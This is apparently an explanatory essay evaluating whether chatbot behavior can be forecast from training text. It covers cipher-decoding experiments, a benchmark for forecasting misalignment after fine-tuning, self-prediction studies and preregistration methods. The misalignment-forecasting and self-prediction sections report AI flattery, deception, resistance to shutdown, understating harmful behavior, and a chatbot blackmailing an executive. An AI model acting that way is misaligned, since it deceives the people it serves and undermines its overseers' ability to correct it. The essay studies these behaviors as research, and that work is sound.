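Many of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "owl" into "bjy". People use rot-13 on online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Someone who knows the rule can decode a nonsense sentence as reliably as a sensible one, so one might expect the same of a language model.

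McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to explain why a model might fail to do this:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second factor, how common the answer is as text, shouldn't matter. But a network learns the first factor imperfectly, so wrong answers keep a little probability, and one that is very common as text can end up more probable than the correct answer.

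One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 ended it with "own". Suppose a network assigns "own" 1,000 times the probability of "owl" at the end of that sentence. The cipher text ends in "bjy", while "own" would have given "bja". If the network misreads the last letter 1% of the time, the cipher text favors "owl" by 99 to 1, and "own" is still more likely by about 10 to 1. If it misreads only one letter in 100,000, "owl" is more likely by about 100 to 1. On this account, such errors should become rarer as models decode more reliably, and they should persist longest where the correct answer is least probable.

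This prediction differs slightly from the continuation claim. When people post a rot-13 message with its solution, the solution is nearly always right, so a perfect continuation of the corpus would also be right. The predicted errors come from a network that has learned the corpus imperfectly and falls back on common phrases.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service. They had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make them even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

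They also predicted which mistakes the models would make. They replaced one word in each original sentence with an unlikely word that had a similar spelling. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". This prediction is unusually specific because it covers which wrong answer the model will give, as well as whether it will give one.

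They tested the effect of how common a task is by comparing pairs of similar tasks. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of them.

| Task | More common version | Less common version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13: about 50% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate a linear function | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
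| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row, on sorting numbers, is a control. In C4, a large collection of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending order is mentioned only about two-thirds as often as descending order. If frequency matters, sorting numbers should be about equally easy in either direction, and it was.

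Difficulty doesn't explain the cipher results. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all 22 others. It decoded 76% of sentences with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2, although a shift of 2 requires less counting.

These results deserve more credit than a typical corpus explanation because the researchers estimated frequencies from web text, not from the models' answers, and applied the same assumption to every task instead of choosing a new genre of text for each. Models did better on the common version in all seven pairs of tasks designed to differ in frequency. Suppose someone who believed the frequency explanation had given each of those results a 90% probability, and a skeptic 50%. If the tasks were independent, seven successes would favor the explanation by (0.9/0.5)⁷, or about 61 to 1. The tasks overlap, so the true ratio is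 lower, but it would still be far higher than for a single anecdote.

Some of the predictions also failed. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 (82%) and 3 (76%). McCoy and colleagues suggested afterwards that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, with fewer forum posts and more articles that explain ciphers. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it for GPT-4. With a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, they could count each shift in the text before testing the model.

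The third prediction, that the probability of the question would "sometimes" affect accuracy, was loose enough to be consistent with all of the results. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% of the least probable ones, as expected, but question probability had no significant effect on its accuracy in three other tasks. In two of the four counting comparisons, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction from the expected one. For example, GPT-4 counted emojis a little better than letters.

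One example shows how easily researchers can fit a theory about text to a surprising result. Adding the sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input" made both models much better at the Celsius calculation, although the sentence contains no useful information. The researchers took this as further evidence that the models are primarily models of word sequences, but they would presumably have said the same if the sentence had made the models worse.

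The researchers based their main predictions on the training objective and do not appear to have registered them formally, so readers have to trust that the predictions came before the results. The predictions were comparative ("X is harder than Y") and did not forecast how large the difference would be. The researchers also chose tasks because they expected models to get them wrong, which is a sensible way to find an effect but does not show how often it matters in ordinary use.

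The analysis considered only pretraining, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training. Its prediction still held for these finished chatbots, at least for this kind of skill.

### What changed with reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason at length before it answers. They wrote that training for reasoning might have removed the effects of text probability, but that o1 had probably also learned to predict text, which might have preserved them. Because they gave reasons to expect either outcome, no result could have counted strongly against their approach.

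The effect of answer probability persisted in o1. In the shift-cipher test, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38.

The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared on the original tests, where o1 did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 again did substantially better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. When a cipher's answer was an improbable sentence, o1 again did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

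They added these harder tests after the original ones had shown no clear difference, so this was a revision of the theory. It was a good revision because it implies that the difference should return whenever a task is hard enough for the model to make mistakes. The length of o1's reasoning also showed a sign of the difference. o1 formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy and from first letters with 100%, but it used far more tokens for second letters. However, three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens.

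Later cipher results support the same conclusion but add little evidence. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at best 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method of writing better task instructions, which improved accuracy more on rare shifts than on common ones. Less practice with rare shifts could explain this difference, but accuracy on those shifts also had more room to improve. The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were already well behind the best available.

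Many of the simple tests are now too easy for newer models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. That experiment didn't vary how probable the answers were as text, and at 99.3% overall, accuracy could hardly differ between probable and improbable answers.

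*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one frontier model could count up to 89 items separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Lists with commas are much more common, so the gap seems to fit a corpus explanation. But the 2023 predictions gave question probability only a minor role, and GPT-4 had counted emojis slightly better than letters, so anyone who now cites the section signs as support is explaining a known result. A fair test would rank twenty other separators by how often they appear in web text, then check whether the model's counting limits follow the same order.

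### Forecasting misbehavior from the training data

Most corpus explanations are about how a chatbot behaves, not about skills like the one ciphers test. *Alignment Forecasting*, published in September 2026, introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question specifies a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehavior, such as flattery, deception or resistance to shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that misbehavior noticeably more common.

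The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain one kind of bad behavior in one field, such as medical answers with invented statistics. Six contain accurate answers to ordinary questions. For the other sixteen, the researchers mixed bad examples into real post-training data, in proportions from zero to half.

To measure each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad option out of four. Each model answered every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning. A failure counted as having "emerged" only if the bad option became more popular by two standards. First, the increase had to be statistically significant across the 200 questions. Second, it had to be larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The researchers measured those changes with the six ordinary datasets and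 set the threshold at

μ + Kσ,

where μ is the average change, σ is its standard deviation, and K is a number chosen for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless cases would pass.

This is much stricter than asking whether a model gave any alarming answers. But the threshold comes from ordinary material, so it may not exclude the effects of harmless but odd training data, which can also make a model look misaligned. In addition, about 15% of the failures that emerged after training on the other datasets involved an increase of less than one percentage point.

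The test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets. The researchers' own forecaster had learned only from other datasets and weaker models, so it could not fit the results it had to predict. This was still not preregistration, because the researchers had run the fine-tuning themselves.

They scored forecasts partly by AUROC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so a forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same AUROC. The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low.

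Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability did poorly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Models that forecast the effects of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, but these were weaker models and may just have been worse forecasters. Showing frontier models what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data raised the frontier models' scores to between 0.72 and 0.76.

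The researchers did better by dividing up the task. One AI model searched each dataset and wrote a short report, and another rated how coherently the data pushed toward each failure mode. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combined four signals:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b.

Here α is the failure mode's base rate in earlier fine-tuning runs, and γ is how coherently the data pushes toward that failure. B, which the researchers call "broad spillover", is the dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode, and b is how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning. The formula expresses each signal in standard deviations from its average.

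| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% forecast every time | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of each failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Combined forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The first row follows from the failure emerging in 22% of the test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the combined forecaster, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that always answering 22% would have earned a better Brier score. It lacked the exact threshold for each model, which put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a person who can tell which datasets look dangerous may be bad at estimating how dangerous they are.

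The base rates used no information about the dataset, yet they beat every frontier model that the researchers asked directly, because some failures are much more common than others. But within any one failure mode, the base-rate forecast is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The combined forecaster scored about 0.79 on that comparison, which shows that reading the data helped predict which dataset would cause a given failure.

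### Does this support the persona account?

The formula weights B most heavily by far. For a case that is average in every way, it gives a probability of 12%. If B and γ both rise by one standard deviation, the probability rises to 48%. B also correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures a dataset caused, and a dataset that caused one failure usually caused many.

This partly supports the persona claim. If bad examples make a model more likely to play a bad character, a strong push toward one kind of misbehavior should produce others. The researchers chose this signal for that reason, then tested it on new models and datasets. The test results are therefore better evidence for the claim than explanations offered after the discovery of emergent misalignment, which had surprised researchers in the survey with decoys.

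However, the result doesn't show that breadth matters more than the push toward a specific failure. B is the highest of a dataset's γ ratings, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.97, so the test can hardly separate them. Removing B and refitting the formula raised AUROC slightly, from 0.797 to 0.809, while removing both signals lowered it to 0.736. Rating the data clearly helps, but the large weight on B is weak evidence for a general bad character. Fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety training would also cause many failures at once.

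The forecaster also provides little information about individual models and mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. For a given dataset, B and γ are the same for every model, and including them didn't improve the ranking of cases within a dataset. A persona account that made predictions about a particular chatbot would have to do more than estimate a dataset's hazard.

A model's answers on a multiple-choice test can also differ from its behavior in conversation. When the researchers removed the training examples that their forecasts flagged, models usually chose fewer bad options, but GPT-4.1's behavior in long conversations was not clearly better than without filtering. So we know that people can partly forecast multiple-choice answers from fine-tuning data, but we don't yet know whether they can forecast behavior in conversation. The benchmark did not test forecasts from a pretraining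 corpus, which is far too large for anyone to read this way.

### Asking the model to predict itself

The persona claim needs an independent description of the chatbot's character, and an easy way to get one would be to ask the chatbot. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such self-descriptions are accurate, using nine sets of behavioral tests and models from six developers.

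One test measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer after a user pushes back, broken down by subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% in every subject, both for itself and for AI assistants in general. The average behavior of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual rates across subjects.

Across all nine sets of tests, models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on those questions, the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behavior better still, at 0.35. The predictions apparently captured something about how AI assistants behave, but almost nothing about how each model differed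 from the others.

Blandfort and Pawar worked out their main claims on one part of the data and registered them before scoring the rest. Three outcomes did not hold up as registered. In the first part, models seemed more accurate about themselves than about other models on two of the nine sets of tests, but this advantage did not reappear in the second part. Without a separate test, someone would probably have come up with an explanation for the advantage.

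One registered prediction, that models would understate their harmful behavior, did hold. In a comparison added later, models estimated a rate of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. Asking about AI assistants in general is therefore a better way to get a model's forecast of bad behavior.

The researchers suggest that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants. This explanation fits the persona selection model, but the researchers raised it only in their discussion and did not test it. Models could also have acquired the picture in post-training, where different developers reward similar replies. A direct test would change how AI assistants appear in the pretraining text, keep post-training the same, and see whether the models' self-descriptions change.

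The study also gives a rough idea of how much any shared influence could explain. The researchers estimated the share of behavior specific to each model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 4% for which exam subjects models found hard, but about 97% in tests of whether agents follow a policy. If developers train on much of the same web text, that text can explain why models find the same subjects hard much more easily than why one agent breaks a rule that another follows.

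In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested predictions they had fixed beforehand and found that shared training data does much more to explain how often models fail than which cases they fail on.

### How detailed the successful predictions were

The corpus explanation has been most successful at predicting which of two similar tasks a model will do worse on. It can sometimes also predict which wrong answer the model will give, if that answer is a common phrase that closely resembles the right one. But it has not predicted how much worse the model will do. Knowing that one cipher is sixty times as common as another isn't enough to predict whether the accuracy gap will be 5 points or 50, and for newer models there may be no measurable gap.

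Reading the fine-tuning data has produced useful probabilities of misbehavior, but they were only modestly better than simple base rates. The combined forecaster's Brier score was about 12% lower than the base rates' score. It predicted whether a type of failure would become more common, not what a model would say or in which conversation.

None of these studies started from a pretraining corpus and predicted that a particular chatbot would despair over a bug, blackmail an executive or tell people to go to bed. Successful predictions about ciphers make it more plausible that text frequencies influence such behavior, but they give little support to any particular explanation of it. Comparable support would require someone to predict the behavior, its context and its rate, ideally before the developer releases the model.

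## A fair scoring procedure, worked through

A fair test of a corpus explanation needs little more than a chatbot, a list of possible behaviors and a few people to write down probabilities. Suppose a company is about to release a new chatbot, and someone expects that in a long, failing coding session it will behave much as people do in text about such sessions. The following steps turn that expectation into a score.

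1. Fix the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt and the sampling settings. A forecaster whose prediction fails could otherwise say that the test used the wrong prompt.
2. List behaviors that might occur, including dull ones. A list of strange behaviors would leave out most of the human habits that chatbots don't show. Someone other than the forecasters should write it.
3. Decide what counts as an occurrence and who judges it. "The chatbot despairs" could mean one sad sentence in a thousand replies, but "two judges find despair in at least 10% of 200 sessions" can turn out to be false.
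4. Have the corpus forecaster and at least one rival give a probability for each behavior. If only the corpus forecaster takes part, a good score may reflect knowledge that every explanation shares.
5. Add a forecaster who uses only base rates, to show how well someone could do without any explanation.
6. Run the sessions, score all the forecasts and publish every result, including the misses.

Researchers who skip the first step can get almost any result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number seen just before. Vaccaro varied the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices to get 2,430 versions of one experiment. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed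 and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

Vaccaro therefore also asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs. Someone who tried fifteen wordings before registering one may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer. If a language model judges the replies, the registration should also include the judge's version and instructions, along with a rule for handling garbled replies and refusals. Gupta and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment show how much these choices matter.

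A less obvious difficulty with the fourth step is that the score measures a forecaster's accuracy, and the forecaster may know things that the explanation doesn't imply. People who have used chatbots for coding know that they sometimes repeat a failed fix, whether or not the explanation is right. To test the explanation itself, the corpus forecaster should get the probabilities from a written rule. The rule could start with how often a base model shows the behavior in the same transcript, then adjust for how much post-training changed similar behaviors in an earlier chatbot.

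Forecasters have to submit all their forecasts before any results are known. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction tournament at the University of York that MacKay was leading with a few matches left. To protect the lead, MacKay replaced honest probabilities with more cautious ones. The tournament used a proper scoring rule, but such a rule rewards honesty only when forecasters want the best expected score, and MacKay wanted to stay in first place.

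Researchers can easily publish their failed predictions if they prepare for it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during pretraining, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had also named seven results that would refute particular claims, and two of them occurred. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report several predictions that held in their simplified models but failed in trained networks.

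### Ten behaviors, two of which occur

In this invented example, the list has ten behaviors. The chatbot might:

- repeat a fix that has already failed
- blame a software library
- express despair
- suggest asking a colleague
- tell the user to take a break
- lose its temper
- ask for payment
- say it has to leave
- switch to another programming language
- reply in a single sentence

When the researchers run the sessions, only the first two behaviors reach the 10% threshold.

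The base-rate forecaster gave every behavior a probability of 0.2, because about a fifth of the behaviors on earlier lists had occurred. The corpus forecaster gave 0.6 to the first four, which are common in threads about stubborn bugs, and 0.1 to the other six. A third forecaster found a precedent for each of the ten somewhere on the web and gave them all 0.9. The table shows the Brier penalty, or squared error, for each behavior.

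| Behaviors | Base rate | Corpus | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 that occurred | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| Despair and asking a colleague, which did not occur | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| The other 6, which did not occur | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.10 | 6.50 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Lower scores are better, so the corpus forecaster wins, and the precedent forecaster does far worse than someone who offered no explanation. The base-rate forecaster was a little lucky that exactly a fifth of the behaviors occurred, but forecasting 0.3 for every behavior would still have scored 0.17.

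A formula that MacKay gives, here with its sign reversed so that lower is better, shows why the scores differ so much. Group the N behaviors by the probability the forecaster gave them. Let f be the share of all behaviors that occurred. For a group g with N_g behaviors, let q_g be the forecast and f_g the share that occurred. The average Brier score is then

f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_g (f − f_g)² + (1/N) Σ N_g (q_g − f_g)².

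The first term is the same for every forecaster, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The second is a credit for separating the behaviors that occur from those that don't. The third is a penalty for probabilities that don't match the frequencies. The corpus forecaster gave 0.6 to four behaviors, half of which occurred, and 0.1 to six, none of which occurred. The credit is (4 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.06 and the penalty is (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.01, so the score is 0.16 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.11.

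Every behavior on the list had a precedent, so the precedent forecaster gave them all the same probability and earns no credit for separating the behaviors that occurred from those that didn't. Forecasting 0.9 when the base rate was 0.2 adds a penalty of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, which brings the total to 0.65. Lower forecasts would reduce the penalty, but even the best single probability, 0.2, would only match the base rate's score of 0.16.

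Beating the base rate isn't enough to show that the training text explains the behavior. A rival who thinks post-training rewards explain it might have assigned a probability of 0.5 each to the repeated fix, the blamed library and the advice to take a break, and 0.1 to each of the rest. That forecast would have scored 0.082. The corpus forecaster would then have shown some knowledge of chatbots, but the rival would have predicted their behavior slightly better.

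### How many cases are enough?

A different outcome for one behavior would have reversed the ranking in the table. If the chatbot had not blamed a library, the corpus forecaster would have scored 0.13 and the base-rate forecaster 0.10. Luck could also have produced the original result, since someone who picked four of the ten behaviors at random would have had a 13% chance of including both that occurred. If the ten cases are independent, the likelihood ratio favors the corpus forecaster over the base rate by only about 4.6 to 1.

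The number of cases needed depends on the average gap between two forecasters' scores, δ, and on how much that gap varies from case to case, measured by its standard deviation s. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, one needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/δ)².

Here δ is 0.05 and s is about 0.25, so n is about 200. With 100 cases, the researchers would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared AI forecasts on 202 tournament questions before and after the models conferred, and calculated that this sample could reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, almost the same as in this example. Only one of its four comparisons was statistically significant.

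Smaller gaps take many more cases to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to distinguish some very good forecasters from the consensus of a prediction market. A corpus explanation only slightly better than the base rate could therefore go undetected for years, though it would also be of little practical use.

The 200 cases have to be reasonably independent. Ten behaviors from the same coding session are not, because a chatbot that loses its temper is probably also more likely to despair. If the researchers use ten behaviors in each of twenty contexts, and the score gaps within a context have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases, or about 380. Running each session more often doesn't solve this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which gives a sample-size formula for comparing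 language models, distinguishes the variation between questions from the variation in a model's answers to one question, and more runs reduce only the second.

A single researcher can manage a few hundred cases. Twenty contexts, each with a list of twenty behaviors, would give 400 forecasts. A program could run the sessions in a day, though writing good lists would take longer.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

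Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist when researchers commit to a plan. With a released chatbot, anyone can get the data in a few minutes. A researcher could secretly try thirty prompts, find one that produces a despairing reply, and then "predict" despair for that prompt.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposed a simple remedy. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the registered test on the first eligible model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies, and it has to specify what happens if the model gives too many unusable answers.

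The proposal is meant to prevent p-hacking, or changing an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. To test it, Thomas and colleagues set two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, a model judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, it read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

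The researchers posed each task in eleven ways, some of which nudged the model toward the false conclusion. They counted p-hacking as successful if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Across 20 models from four companies, it succeeded 23 times with the reviews and 44 times with the diaries. When they tried the same setup on the next model released, it failed in 17 of the 23 review cases and 32 of the 44 diary cases, or about 73% overall.

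They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so on Grok. When the researchers simulated a cheat who registers the most promising setup, at least 60% of the false effects still failed to recur on the next model.

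The diary results need careful interpretation because 53% is a low threshold for success. Of the 184 combinations of model and setup that gave usable answers, 44 (24%) passed it. Among setups that had worked on one model, 27% worked on the next, so a setup chosen for its success was hardly more likely to succeed again than any other. The proposal can remove the benefit of searching only if this is true. But many of the original successes were probably due to chance rather than reliable tricks for manipulating a model. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level that an ordinary one-sided test on 100 pairs would require. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tricks that work strongly on many models.

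A method that never detected anything would also block every false effect, so Thomas and colleagues checked whether theirs could detect real ones. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. Testing on the next model detected these effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. The wait for the next eligible model is also short, with a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study.

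Both tasks asked for one of two labels, so we don't know how well the results carry over to behavior in long conversations. The method has a further advantage for corpus explanations, though, because no one, including the explainer, has seen how the new model behaves. The best candidates are open models whose developers also release the base version. The researchers can then specify in the registration that the corpus forecast will be the base model's measured rate plus a stated adjustment, and calculate it before they run the chatbot.

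The registration should also specify what a failure would mean, because a defender of a corpus explanation could otherwise blame any miss on the new model's post-training. If the explanation concerns text that all developers use, its predictions should beat the base rate on average across the next several models. If it concerns one company's chatbot, the eligible model should be that company's next release.

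### Behaviors that are already known

It is too late to preregister a prediction that Gemini would say "I am a disgrace." We can still estimate how predictable such a behavior was, but every method is weaker than a real forecast.

The simplest way to avoid hindsight bias is to use forecasters who don't know what happened. Many people have never heard of Gemini's outburst, and they can read the start of the coding session and give probabilities for a list of possible replies. The researchers should ask them afterwards whether they had heard of the case, and exclude those who had. The researchers can also use a language model whose training text ends before the incident.

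Another method is to mix real behaviors with invented ones, as Betley's team did in its survey before announcing emergent misalignment, and ask for the probability that each is real. If half the list is invented, a forecaster who can't tell the difference should answer 0.5 every time and will score 0.25. Someone who finds every behavior easy to explain and answers 0.9 every time will score (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41.

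If the only available explainers already know the outcome, they can also try to explain the opposite outcome. In three experiments reported in 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew a study's result tended to think they could have predicted it. This bias shrank when people had to consider how the research could have turned out differently, but it did not disappear, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023). Explaining the opposite outcome therefore can't turn an explanation into a prediction.

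The basic bias was replicated in at least one large study. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which repeated the first of the three experiments with 608 participants and found a standardized difference of 0.40. But when Munnich and colleagues tested 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, they found little bias. All of their participants had explained an alternative outcome before giving their ratings, and they suspect that this removed the bias. But they had no group that skipped the exercise, so the bias may instead have been weak with their materials.

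Asking for a few reasons why the outcome might have been different is better than asking for many. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Sanna and colleagues about the same war between the British and the Gurkhas that Fischhoff had used. People who listed two thoughts about an alternative outcome considered it more likely, but those who had to list ten considered it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the outcome was implausible. Someone who explains Gemini's despair from its training text could therefore begin by listing two reasons, also from the training text, why it might have stayed patient. If those reasons come as easily as the explanation did, the explanation has not shown why Gemini despaired instead of staying patient.

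A variation on this exercise can measure the bias. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, tell one that a chatbot despaired and the other that it stayed patient, and ask each how probable that behavior was, given the training text. If the definitions of despair and patience don't overlap, the two true probabilities add up to at most 1. If both groups answer 0.8 on average, their answers add up to 1.6, so they have overestimated by at least 0.6 in total. Researchers could compare this excess for corpus explanations and reward-based explanations. If it is larger for corpus explanations, people find those easier to fit to any outcome.

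### Objections to keeping score

Some defenders of simulator theory and the persona selection model would say that these are guides to thought and that grading them as forecasts is unfair. A guide can be valuable without giving probabilities, since it may suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have run. But Marks and colleagues recommend asking "What would the Assistant do?" as a way to predict a chatbot's behavior, and researchers can test whether the question helps. They could teach the persona selection model to a random half of a group of forecasters, give the other half an equally long lesson on how post-training works, and compare the Brier scores of the two halves' predictions about the next model. If the scores are the same, the persona selection model may still be a good source of ideas, but its supporters should not cite a chatbot's behavior as one of its successes.

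Vaccaro's proposal lets researchers explore as much as they like, provided that they label the results as exploratory and test the interesting ones separately. This addresses the objection that registration penalizes exploration. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, and a rule that allowed only registered experiments would have badly harmed the field. Evidence from psychology suggests that the label matters. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration curbing selective reporting, though researchers may also register different kinds of questions.

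Registration requires writing lists, finding rivals and waiting for a release, which is too much work for a passing remark about a chatbot's odd reply. Someone making such a remark need only say how probable the same behavior is in a similar context that nobody has tried. The full procedure is for claims that people intend to rely on, such as the claim that stories about evil AI cause blackmail.

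Published predictions may enter the training text of later models and change the behavior they predict. If a registration describes in detail how the next chatbot will despair, a model trained on it might despair more often. Developers might also read the prediction and train the behavior away. The short wait helps, since a model released ten days after a registration almost certainly finished pretraining before the registration was published. For longer waits, researchers can keep the prediction private and publish only its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so readers can later check that nobody has altered the prediction.

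*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) uses this method and shows one of its weaknesses. The researchers published a hash of their plan and the time they froze it, to the second. The only evidence for that time is in their private records, so outsiders can confirm what the plan said but not when the researchers wrote it. Posting the hash on a public registry before the test would fix that. Someone could still post twenty hashes of contradictory predictions and later reveal only the file that proved right. To prevent this, forecasters should put all their predictions in one file and name the date they will release it.
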